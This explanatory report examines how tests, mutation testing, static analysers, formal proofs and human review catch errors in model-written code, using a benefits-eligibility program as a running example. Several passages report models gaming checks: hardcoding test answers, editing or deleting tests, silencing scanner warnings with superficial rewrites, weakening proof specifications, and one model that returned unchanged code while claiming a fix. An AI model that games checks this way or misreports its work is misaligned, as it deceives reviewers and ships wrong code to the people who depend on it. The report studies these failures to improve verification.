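Maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to fix the bug or broke other code, and others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so fewer than half of the patches gave wrong results. Bad style wouldn't make Maya lose her benefit, although it could make the error harder for a reviewer to spot. METR points out that the models had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

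### Correct patches that fail

Tests can also reject correct code. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover two bugs besides the one in the description.

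The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI reviewed, which it chose because a model often failed them. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, and the share is higher if any of the tasks OpenAI didn't review are flawed. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. METR's maintainers looked at rejected patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch, but the sample is small and comes from three projects.

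OpenAI also found that every model it examined could recite parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. In February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which it later audited too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and some because they are too weak, and withdraws the recommendation. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) dates the withdrawal to July 2026 and complains that OpenAI published neither audit's verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't check them or remove the bad tasks.

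Scores on either benchmark are now weak evidence of how well the best models write code. The audits of passing patches are less affected, since a patch that crashes on missing data is wrong whether or not the task was in the model's training data.

Newer benchmarks are designed to avoid these problems. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades patches on criteria written by open-source maintainers, and a patch that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code from companies, including work on billing and tax calculation, which is closer to the programs a benefits office needs. Its best performer, Claude Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8%. With only ten tasks, the benchmark provides little evidence about any one kind of work.

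### Tests written by models

A model that writes a test can get the expected result from the rule or from the code. Suppose an official shows a model the faulty SNAP program and asks for tests. The model can follow the code, which refuses Maya and Tom, and write a test that expects a refusal. That test passes now and will fail as soon as someone corrects the program. Programmers do use tests like this to notice when a change alters results that were supposed to stay the same, but these tests record what the program does, which may not be what it should do.

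The tests in the SWE-bench audits also took their expected results from code, in this case the developers' own fix. For example, when Wang and colleagues' model wrote a test that the human fix failed, they had the model repair the test until the fix passed. EvalPlus used its reference solutions in much the same way. In all these experiments, models were good at finding inputs that revealed errors, but the expected results came from code that people had already checked, which an office with only a model's program does not have.

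Models can also copy too much from the code they are shown. In the SWE-ABS study, GPT-5 saw the human fix while it wrote tests, and a further step was meant to remove any details peculiar to that fix. SWE-ABS inspected the results for all 500 tasks and still found 53 where the new tests required such details. The fix was correct in these cases, but the tests wrongly rejected valid alternatives. If a model had copied from a faulty program in the same way, its tests would have required the faulty behavior.

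Ma and colleagues tested whether a model can state the intended behaviour without seeing a solution. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 only the bug report and the project's code, and asked it to write a formal specification of what a correct fix should do. Three model auditors examined each specification. On average across three formal languages, 56% were acceptable. The main problem was that 42.5% left out part of the required behaviour, so wrong code could have satisfied them. A less common fault, found in 13.1%, was a requirement that correct code would violate.

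The model also wrote a specification and a patch for the same task. When the patch failed the benchmark's tests, the specification failed the audit 92% of the time, compared with 51% when the patch passed. This could happen if the model misread the report once and carried the mistake into both, or if some tasks are hard and models do everything worse on them. The auditors were also language models, so they may have missed some shared mistakes.

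In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of 39 sources, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn that a newly generated test can rest on the same interpretation of the report as the broken patch. They don't estimate how often this happens, which is s in the previous section's simple model of shared misreadings. The benchmark studies don't determine s either.

### Mutation testing

In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every mutant. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

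The SNAP program that counts everyone at the address can serve as an example. It passed four tests: one person at $1,729 passes, one person at $1,730 doesn't, Maya and Tom don't, and nine people with $700 each do. Here are four possible mutants:

| Change to the program | Result |
|---|---|
| `<=` becomes `<` in the last line | Killed: the person at exactly $1,729 is now over the limit |
| `limit +=` becomes `limit -=` | Killed: the limit for nine people drops to $5,421, below their $6,300 |
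| `size - 8` becomes `size + 8` | Survives: the limit for nine people rises to $16,509, and they still pass |
| `size > 8` becomes `size >= 8` | Survives: for eight people the program now adds $616 × 0, which changes nothing |

The third mutant survives because no test has a large household that should be refused. A household of nine people with $740 each has $6,660, just over its limit of $6,653, and adding it as a test kills the mutant. The fourth mutant behaves like the original on every input, so no test can kill it and the tester should leave it out of the score. With the extra test, the suite kills the other three mutants and scores 100%.

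Mutation testing can reveal weaknesses that coverage misses, since the original four tests already ran every line. Liu and colleagues compared the two measures by picking small subsets of their EvalPlus tests. About 11 tests per task, chosen to keep the full set's coverage, lowered GPT-4's score from 88.4% to 86.0%. About the same number, chosen to catch the same mutants (programs with deliberately added errors) as the full set, lowered it to 82.9%. For several weaker models, the two subsets gave similar or identical scores. Tests chosen because they had caught wrong programs by other models lowered GPT-4's score to 78.7%, close to the 76.2% from the full set. Real mistakes by other models were probably a better guide to GPT-4's mistakes than artificial ones.

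SWE-ABS used GPT-5 to write more realistic mutants, which are plausible patches that pass the existing tests but don't fix the reported bug. The first batch of new tests caught at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for code that hadn't yet been run brought this to 198, and adding tests aimed at the mutants brought it to 251. *Probe to Generate* (2026) takes a similar approach and gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The developers had changed a function that cleans up text, and their tests checked that function's output. A variant passed all of these tests even though it left out a necessary change to the code that handles links. Meta also generates tests from mutants, as Harman and colleagues describe in a 2025 paper that SWE-ABS builds on.

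A perfect mutation score doesn't show that the tests' expected answers are right. Suppose a mutation tool happened to fix the faulty SNAP program by making it count only the people who share food with the applicant. The program would then approve Maya, the test that expects her to be refused would fail, and the tool would count the fix as a fault the tests had caught.

### Passing without solving the task

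A model can also pass the tests without doing what they were meant to check. Most crudely, it can store the expected answers in the program, which then returns "refuse" for the exact incomes in the test but doesn't work for anyone else. A model that can edit the tests may change or delete them. A patch can also remove a symptom without fixing the bug. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a mathematics library wrongly reported an error about imaginary coordinates whenever a certain setting was off. The tool's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates in that case, so the tests passed, but the library then accepted points that it should have refused.

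This problem is older than language models. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of early repair programs in which the software under repair helped evaluate its own tests. Today's models can also predict how they will be graded. While working on a Django task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior." It got the right answer by recalling, from the project's later release notes, a parameter that the task description didn't explicitly call for. OpenAI reports that the model solved 31 tasks that its reviewers had considered almost impossible.

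Ordinary benchmarks make it hard to judge how often models exploit tests, because a patch written to exploit the tests can look the same as an honest mistake. Ma and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zhong and colleagues that found passing but incorrect solutions for a large proportion of problems from SWE-bench and other benchmarks. One way to separate exploitation from error is to make the tests contradict the task description, so that a program can pass only by ignoring the description. The faulty SNAP tests would work for this. Given the regulation and those tests, a model should report the conflict over Maya. If it writes code that refuses her without reporting the conflict, it has followed the tests over the regulation.

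Hiding the tests from the model until the program is finished takes little effort and prevents the crudest tricks, but it doesn't help when the expected answers in the hidden tests are wrong.

### From bug reports to legal rules

Nearly all of this evidence comes from general programming, where people broadly agree on the right answer, such as whether a list is sorted. For SWE-bench, the developers' merged fix settles most questions, and an auditor can check a patch by running it alongside that fix. SWE-ABS lists its need for a reference solution as a limitation of its method. An agency writing a program for a new benefit has no such solution.

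When a wrong patch passes on SWE-bench, the usual reason is that the tests lacked the right input or were never run. Someone who understood the bug wrote the expected answers. If the developers misunderstood their own users, the audits can't detect it, since they treat the developers' fix as correct. So the studies mainly measure errors that better inputs could catch, and measure little of the problem of wrong expected answers. If an office lets one model write both the program and the tests, the share of wrong programs that pass could be higher than on the benchmark.

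Other differences could make generated benefits code better. SWE-bench patches have to fit into large projects with many files, while a program like the SNAP one fits on a page. But Szych and Schwerk (2026) note in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* that most benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks, whereas a full benefits system has many rules that depend on each other. A model's memory may help with an old federal rule that many public calculators already apply, but not with a state's amendment from last month. It would be unwise to take 10%, 20% or any other share from these studies as the error rate of generated benefits code.

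### What tests still contribute

Unit tests are still worth running. In Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an engineer at the security firm describes a patch that Claude wrote for the engineer's own tool, which searches for copied code. Claude attributed a crash to a complicated function and rewrote it. Even the engineer found the explanation plausible, and the crash was gone, but the tool's output was now empty and its unit tests failed. The real cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capitalization. A reviewer who checked neither the output nor the tests might well have accepted the patch.

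Strengthening tests is also cheap. The SWE-ABS method cost about $5 in model use for each task whose tests it improved. Rerunning existing tests costs even less, and in Wang and colleagues' study that alone exposed 7.8% of the passing patches as incorrect.

Tests can improve code as well as grade it. A coding agent typically runs the tests, reads the error messages, changes the program and tries again. Wu and colleagues report an earlier experiment on small programs in which repair tools given stronger tests produced code that also did better on separate tests. How much a model gains from such feedback depends on whether the tests or specification it works from are correct. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of tasks unaided. Having the model first write its own formal specification and check its work against it made almost no difference, with between 83.8% and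 85.6% of tasks solved. When given a correct specification, the model solved about 95%. Part of this gain came from learning which functions to change, but that information alone raised the score only to 88.2%.

The equivalent of the correct specification for a benefits office is a set of cases worked out by someone who knows the law. For tax software, it could be a set of worked returns. A model that had the lawyer's answer for Maya could run the SNAP program, find that it rejects her, and look for the reason. If the model had only its own tests, all four would pass and it would stop checking.

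## Measurements of static tools and formal proof

Static tools and proof checkers examine the code itself, so nobody has to choose test inputs or work out an expected answer for each one. Instead, static tools compare the code with general rules about what code should never do, while a proof checker compares it with a specification that someone has written for that particular program.

### Four kinds of static tool

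A type checker works out what kind of value each part of a program can hold and reports operations that those values don't support. Suppose a function looks up an applicant's income and returns a number, or Python's `None` if there is no record. If the next line adds $50 to the result, the type checker reports an error, even if every applicant in the tests has a record.

A linter can catch a name that the program never defines. If a programmer types `limt` for `limit`, Python raises no error until it runs that line, so the misspelling can go undetected for years in a rarely used branch. Common tools such as Pylint also cover style and naming, as *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025) notes, so many of their warnings are unrelated to whether the program gives the right result.

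A data-flow security scanner marks values from outside the program as untrusted and follows them through assignments and function calls. It raises an alarm if an untrusted value reaches a dangerous operation without first passing through a step that makes it safe. The classic defect of this kind is SQL injection. For example, a program might paste an applicant's surname into a database command, and someone could enter text containing another command in the surname field.

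Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. Suppose a program divides a payment by `adults - carers`. The tool represents the two inputs as A and C, works out that the division fails when A − C = 0, and uses a solver to check whether the earlier lines allow that. The solver might return A = 1 and C = 1, a home whose only adult is a carer, and the programmer can then run that case. The number of paths through a program can double with every `if`, so on large programs these tools usually have to stop early and may miss defects.

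### How often security scanners are right

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two widely used scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, with human judgement. The study used 1,080 programs that GPT-4o had written for 108 tasks, each designed around one known security weakness. One reviewer checked every program for its task's weakness and a second checked a tenth of them, with very high agreement. The reviewers found the weakness in 39% of the programs.

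| Alarm counted when | Share of vulnerable programs caught | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL raises it | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep raises it | 54% | 52% |
| Both tools raise it | 30% | 76% |

These figures imply that an office running both tools and investigating every alarm would catch about 58% of the vulnerable programs and find that about half of the alarms were false.

Semgrep passed 60% of the programs as secure, almost the same as the reviewers' 61%. But these were often different programs, and the totals matched only because the missed flaws and false alarms roughly cancelled out. A study that used Semgrep to measure how secure a model's code is could get the total right and still be wrong about a third of the individual programs. Calling every program secure would have matched the reviewers 61% of the time, which is also the agreement that Firouzi and Ghafari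 report for CodeQL. (CodeQL's figures in the table imply about 68%, so one of the published numbers may be wrong.)

One of the flaws that both tools missed was in code meant to redirect users only to pages on one trusted site. The code checked the address against a pattern, but a carefully written address could match the pattern and still lead elsewhere. GPT-4o had repeatedly offered this code as secure. When the researchers mentioned "open redirect risks", it found the flaw and fixed it.

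The study covers one model from 2024, and the reviewers looked only for each task's own weakness, so these rates may not hold for other code. But other work also finds large gaps. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) cites studies in which a leading scanner flagged about half of the real code changes that introduced a vulnerability. In *LLM-CSEC* (2025), CodeQL and Snyk Code gave different results on the same model-written C and C++ code because they use different rules.

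*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) points out that a superficial rewrite can silence a scanner's warning without removing the flaw. A model that is graded by a scanner and told to clear all warnings may therefore produce code that is harder to check and no safer.

### Defects that depend on the rule

All the defects described so far are visible in the code alone. Pasting untrusted text into a database command is wrong in both a tax program and a video game, and no program should use a name it never defines. One tool can therefore check millions of unrelated programs for these defects.

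Some security flaws can be identified only with knowledge from outside the code. A program that lets every caseworker open every applicant's file could be a serious leak at one agency and official policy at another. Identifying a misread rule depends entirely on such knowledge. The SNAP program that counts everyone at an address contains no operation that a scanner would flag as suspicious, and neither does the correct version. Someone could write a special scanner rule, such as one that flags any function that adds up incomes without checking who shares food, but they would already have to know the legal definition of a household.

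### Three checks on the same 212 changes

Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, checked the same patches with static analysis, tests and manual inspection. They chose 212 small changes that people had made to eight open-source C projects, including the video software FFmpeg. Of these, 187 fixed bugs and 25 added features. GPT-4o and two smaller models that run on a laptop each had one attempt at each change, given the original file and a description of the change, usually the human programmer's own.

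The researchers ran the Clang static analyser on every patch, and then the project's tests where they existed. Two PhD students also inspected every patch, tracing how it handled inputs that triggered the original bug.

| Result | GPT-4o | Ministral3 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues found by static analysis (61 in the human versions) | 159 | 188 | 53 |
| Passed the tests, of 157 changes with tests | 124 | 84 | 77 |
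| Failed the tests | 19 | 33 | 21 |
| Could not be compiled or run | 14 | 40 | 59 |
| Judged correct on inspection, of all 212 | 69 | 34 | 48 |
| Passed the tests but wrong, at least | 64 | 54 | 34 |

The last row follows from the others. For example, GPT-4o wrote 69 correct patches, but 9 of them were for a project without tests, so at most 60 of the 124 patches that passed were correct. At least 64, just over half, were wrong.

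Static analysis was good at finding code that could not work at all. It found 31 undeclared names and 40 other errors of syntax or meaning in GPT-4o's patches, and none of either in the human versions. When asked for a function that returns the size of a table, GPT-4o called `hashtable_size`, which did not exist in the project. The analyser's subtler warnings are harder to interpret. It reported 18 places where GPT-4o's code might use an empty memory address, but also 23 in the human versions, which the projects had accepted. Qwen3-Coder's low total is misleading because 44 of its patches were empty or incomplete, so the analyser had little to report.

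The tests missed so much because many of the changes had no test for the new behaviour. The old tests had passed before the bug was fixed, so they also passed if a patch did nothing. GPT-4o returned the code unchanged in 15 cases, at least once with a confident statement that it had fixed the problem.

Inspection showed that 143 of GPT-4o's patches were wrong. Of these, 29 used undeclared names, which any compiler would have rejected. Another 76 attempted the change but made it incorrectly, 14 made only part of the fix, 9 deleted unrelated code, and 15 left the code unchanged. A reviewer has to know what a patch was for to recognise most of the 143 as wrong.

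Even the human version is not always a reliable standard for correctness. According to its description, the table function should return 0 if its input is of the wrong type. All three models' versions did this, but the human programmer's version returned −1.

These models are old or small. Current coding agents compile their code and fix the errors, which should remove nearly all the undeclared names. Rerunning the old tests would not reveal a bug that none of them covers.

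### How a formal proof works

The specification for a formal proof has preconditions, which state what the program may assume about its inputs, and postconditions, which state what must be true of the result. Suppose a tax act reads, "A person who files a return late owes $5 for each day of delay, up to $60." Here is a program for this rule in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker:

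```dafny
method LateFee(days: int) returns (fee: int)
  requires days >= 0
  ensures fee == (if 5 * days < 60 then 5 * days else 60)
{
  if days < 12 {
    fee := 5 * days;
  } else {
    fee := 60;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the `ensures` line is the postcondition. Dafny translates the whole method into logical formulas and has a solver look for a delay of zero or more days at which the fee violates the postcondition. No such delay exists, so Dafny accepts the program for every possible delay. If the programmer had typed 15 instead of 12, the solver could find a counterexample at 13 days, where the program would charge $65.

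A longer program requires more work from its author. For a loop, the author has to supply an invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass. In a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n, for example, the running total after i passes is always i × (i + 1) / 2. A large proof may also need many lemmas, which are smaller facts proved separately. Verus does similar checking for Rust programs. In Lean, which mathematicians also use, a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step of a proof.

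This kind of checking suits language models well, because the checker rejects any step that a model makes up. But a model can get around it by using Dafny commands that accept a statement without proof, by weakening the specification, or by changing the meaning of a word in it. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, gives the example of redefining "is greatest" as "is in the set", which makes the theorem much weaker although it looks the same. Serious evaluations therefore ban such commands and check that the model has not changed the specification.

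### Success rates on verified code

Results depend heavily on what the model is given. When it gets both the program and the specification and only has to write the proof, the best systems now solve most tasks. On DafnyBench, which contains 782 programs with the hints for the checker removed, the best result in the original 2024 study was about 68%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports about 89% for the best single model in a later comparison from the Vericoding benchmark. In June 2026, Breen, Letson and colleagues reached 92.7% in *AxDafny* by returning the checker's error messages to the model for up to 20 attempts. In October, Lwin found that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex proved 93 to 100 of 100 Lean tasks without special tools. Under a stricter rule about unproved assumptions, some of which came from the surrounding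 projects, the range was 82 to 89.

Many of these tasks come with the necessary lemmas, which someone would have to discover in practice. *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) removed the lemmas from six Rust projects. With a budget of $5 per attempt, GPT-6 Sol still proved 52 of 60 sampled targets, often using a different approach from the original proof. The study also tested the model on intermediate versions of each target that kept some of the original proof. The model reliably solved only an estimated 35% of all these versions, because it failed mostly on the targets with the longest proofs, which have the most versions.

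Success rates are lower when the model receives only the specification and must write both program and proof. *P³* (August 2026) reports a 74.6% success rate for Claude Opus 4.7 on VERINA, a set of 189 small Lean tasks. Breen and colleagues' system solved 56.4% of 250 competition problems in Dafny. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used 43 whole projects, each with many interdependent functions, and the best agent completed 27.

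An agency would usually have to start from an ordinary description and write the specification too, which is harder still. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,006 competition problems. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of them and a correct specification for 57.2%. Given a correct program and specification, it proved that the program met the specification for 13.8%, and it completed the whole task for only 6.8%. But it had only one attempt at each task. On a sample of 200 problems, ten rounds of error messages raised its success rate on proofs to 48.5%.

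Agents with proof tools do far better on CLEVER, a set of 161 easier problems in Lean. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write the specification, program and proof. It succeeded on 151 of the 157 solvable problems, if one accepts the agent's judgement that its specifications were valid. CLEVER's official scoring also requires a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to the benchmark's. The best result by that standard was 59 of 161, up from 1 in the original study. Most of the difference between 151 and 59 is due to faults in the benchmark's specifications.

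These benchmarks consist mostly of algorithms and systems software. For a benefits program, the proof is probably easier, but getting the specification right may well be harder.

### Specifications that are weak or wrong

A weak specification accepts programs that it should reject. If the `ensures` line for the late fee were only `0 <= fee <= 60`, the correct program would satisfy it, but so would a program that never charged anyone.

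At the extreme, a program has no postcondition at all. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a tool then translates it into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for the HumanEval tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For these programs, Dafny had checked basic properties, such as that the program would finish, but not whether the answer was right. The example in the method's prompt had no postcondition either, so the model was following the example. Reporting the 99.1% as the share of programs proved correct would be a mistake.

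Vempaty and colleagues' system requires each verified component of a program to have at least one postcondition that refers to a separately written specification. Even so, 11.5% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Weak specifications probably explain some of these failures, but translation errors or faulty tests could explain others.

Breen and colleagues got a more encouraging result with specifications they had reviewed and corrected beforehand. They translated 127 verified programs into Python and ran the original competition tests. Of these, 89 failed, all because they ran out of time or memory. The tests found no wrong answers, though a program that ran out of time might have given one if it had finished. The specifications included no speed requirements, so the proofs didn't cover speed.

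Experts can overlook weaknesses even in a very short specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a two-line specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists have in common. It requires that everything in the result appears in both lists and that nothing appears twice. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it.

An automatic check found this gap. It takes an example with a known correct answer, changes the answer, and tests whether the specification still accepts it. Xie and colleagues used a similar method on their benchmark after human experts had reviewed the specifications, and found 60 that accepted wrong answers. One, for a program that finds positions in a list, accepted −9 and −8. The method works only if someone already knows the right answers, and Lahiri concludes that there is "no oracle for specification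 correctness other than the user".

Sosso and colleagues report the highest error rate. They audited CLEVER and found faults in 80 of its 161 human-written specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. In 48 cases the main problem was the translation into Lean. A common slip was writing "and" where the author meant "if … then". In a benefits rule, this would turn "if a person is over 65, they get the supplement" into "the person is over 65 and gets the supplement". No program can satisfy the second version, because a program can't make every applicant older than 65. In 21 cases the specification's author had misinterpreted the description, which this report calls a misreading.

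Attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. An impossible requirement is noticed because it blocks the proof, but a missing requirement makes the proof easier and so can go unnoticed. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the faulty specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, or that the supplied program violates it. These proofs uncovered several errors that human reviewers had missed, but the method cannot expose a wrong rule that the supplied program also follows.

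Comparing two separately written specifications exposed most of CLEVER's faults. Three AI systems each wrote a specification from the problem description and tried to prove it equivalent to the benchmark's. No system succeeded on 76 of the 81 problems with a faulty specification or supporting definition. On some of the other five, a system succeeded because its own version had the same fault. This suggests that the models seldom repeated the human authors' mistakes. However, most of those mistakes were slips in Lean, which a second author has no particular reason to repeat, whereas two authors might misread a confusing text in the same way. The audit also found 13 problems where both specifications were reasonable readings of an ambiguous description.

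### When the specification is as long as the program

The best argument for proof is that it covers every input, including inputs from groups too rare to appear in a random sample. It can also reduce how much an expert has to read. The specification of a sorting program requires the output to contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. A model might write a thousand lines of fast, obscure code to do this, and an expert who trusts the proof checker could ignore all of them.

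The late fee's specification doesn't save the reader as much work. Its `ensures` line is shorter than the program, but both include the daily rate, the maximum and when each applies. Legal rules consist largely of amounts, limits and exceptions, and a full specification has to include them all. Even in Xie and colleagues' competition problems, the median specification has 26 lines and the median program has 33. A tax lawyer therefore saves little work by reading the specification instead of the program, and may find logical notation harder to read than code.

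Proof can still prevent coding errors in such a program. The specification can follow the wording of the act, "$5 for each day, up to $60", while the program uses the number 12, which is not in the act. If the legislature raised the rate to $7 and a programmer updated it in both the specification and the program but left the 12, the program would charge $63 for a nine-day delay, and Dafny would reject it.

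An agency can also prove short statements that a lawyer can easily check, such as that the fee never exceeds $60 and never falls as the delay grows. The proofs cover every input, but the statements are weak specifications because a program with the wrong daily rate could satisfy both.

A misreading can lie outside the proof. Suppose another section of the act defines "day" as a working day. A return due on Friday that arrives on Monday is then one day late, and the fee is $5. If the office's software counts calendar days, it passes the number 3 to the program, which charges $15. The proof is still valid because the specification describes what to do with the number of days, not how to count them. A specification that covered the counting would need a calendar with weekends and public holidays, and its author would have to know how the act defines "day".

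People may find such an error more easily by considering a particular case than by reading a specification. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that has a model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they give different results. The user then sees a proposed test and judges whether its result is right. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with the tool. For the late fee, the user might have to judge whether a return due on Friday and filed on Monday should cost $15. A tax official could do that without knowing Dafny, but the tool would find the difference only if at least one candidate program counted working days.

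## Studies of code review by people and by language models

Tests and proofs compare a program with something that somebody wrote down beforehand. A reviewer can in principle do more. Someone who reads the SNAP program next to the federal regulation may notice that `household = residents` ignores the rule about buying and preparing food together. Most experiments on review have measured errors that are easier to find than this one, and reviewers often miss even those.

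### How many defects people find

Researchers usually measure review by planting known defects in a change and counting the reviewers who find them. In *First Come First Served* (2022), an experiment from before ChatGPT, 106 people reviewed a change with two planted defects. Of these reviewers, 52 found an unhandled corner case and 50 found a missing `break`, an instruction that ends a loop or branch. Whether they found the corner case depended on where its file came in the change (p = 0.011), but the experiment showed no clear effect of position for the missing `break`.

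An older figure from IBM looks much better. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) reports that inspection of one IBM system found 38 defects per thousand lines of code, against 8 for unit tests, and 82% of all the defects found in the released product. Inspection was slower than today's code review, with structured meetings and assigned roles. The two percentages also have different denominators. The researchers in 2022 knew every defect they had planted, whereas the IBM total includes only defects that someone eventually found, so a misread rule that nobody noticed would not lower the 82%.

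Larger changes seem to get worse reviews. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites earlier work that links changes with more lines or files to less effective review, and notes that reviewers pay less attention to the later parts of a change. An earlier eye-tracking study found that people who looked at buggy code for longer found more bugs, but the extra time may be a result of finding bugs rather than the cause, since people keep looking at a bug they have just spotted. Expertise probably matters more than procedure. According to the 2020 paper, Porter and colleagues found that reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found, and that changing the review process made almost no difference.

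Reviewers of code for a benefits program also need to know the law, which the programmers in these experiments did not. Anyone who knows the programming language can see that a `break` is missing, but someone who has never read the SNAP regulation has no reason to object to a line that counts everyone at the address.

Reviewers also spend much of their effort on matters other than whether the code does the right thing. *Does Order Matter?* cites a study in which 75% of the defects found in review concerned maintainability, meaning how easy the code is to read and change. In another study, only 15% of the changes made after review changed what the code did. A program can therefore receive many comments and small improvements without anyone checking its central rule.

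### Whether people read model-written code differently

Knowing that a model wrote the code may make reviewers more careful. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), developers checked and repaired buggy code from GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant. The researchers told only some of them where the code came from. The informed group did better on eight bugs, the same on three and worse on one. Its members also tended to have a higher mental workload. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the experiment had 28 participants. With a larger group, the result could easily change. The participants were also unreliable at recognising machine-written code without being told.

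In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of labelling code as AI-generated from the effect of the code's quality. They recorded the eye movements of 32 practitioners who were shown four Python files, each about 77 lines long. People had written all of the code, but some passages carried a comment attributing them to a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI, along with the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Some participants saw a passage with this label, and others saw the same passage without it.

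Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex passages. But the length of their eye movements, which Khojah and colleagues used as a measure of thoroughness, did not change. The researchers had planted faults in the files but chose not to score whether participants found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped participants find more faults.

Fourteen of the 32 participants used the prompt during their review, either as background or as a requirement to check the code against. This could help them find coding errors, but code that repeats a misreading in the prompt will seem correct.

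In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents said they were more likely to withhold approval from AI-written changes than from human-written ones when they were still uncertain. Before approving an AI-written change, they said they gave more weight to their own reasoning than to tests or explanations. Their technical reasons for stopping a review were much the same for both kinds of change, as was the range of checks they used. These findings are self-reported, and the study did not observe the reviews.

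### A one-word change at sketch.dev

Schneier on Security's *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (August 2025) describes an outage at sketch.dev, a maker of AI coding tools. A language model was refactoring the company's code (reorganising it without changing what it does). While moving a block to another file, the model changed a `break`, which ends a loop, to a `continue`, which starts the loop's next pass. Code that should have logged an error and stopped instead repeated forever, and the system crashed.

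People had reviewed the change. The team's explanation, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Let AI Dangle*, is that they missed it because it was "a small enough change in a larger code movement". Review tools show deleted lines in red and added lines in green, so when a block moves between files, the reviewer has to compare a long red passage in one place with a long green one in another by eye. The team said that Git, the standard tool for tracking changes, detects when a whole file moves but not when a block within a file does. They also said they had run into the same kind of error long before language models existed.

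This was a coding error, since nobody intended the loop to run forever, and the crash soon exposed it. A similar slip in benefits software might not cause a crash. Suppose a model moved SNAP's household rules to a new file and dropped the exception for people under 22 who live with their parents. The software would still run, but families like Leo's would get different answers. Refactoring should leave every answer unchanged, so any difference between the old and new versions' answers on the same applications would reveal the slip.

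### Review at a company where models write most changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to review when the amount of code grows faster than the number of people who can read it. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached the goal after ten months, by which time about 90% of its pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

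The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Automated review made up much of the difference.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |

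Approvals without comment stayed at about half of all pull requests. These figures measure the depth of review only roughly, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, or comment only on a variable's name. Still, the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Most of the extra work evidently went into approvals that left no record of what the reviewer had checked.

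He et al. compared individual changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to review and drew about 9% more human comments, but went through no more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. People may well look harder at a model's code when they review it, as the eye-tracking experiment suggests, but review a smaller share of the code overall.

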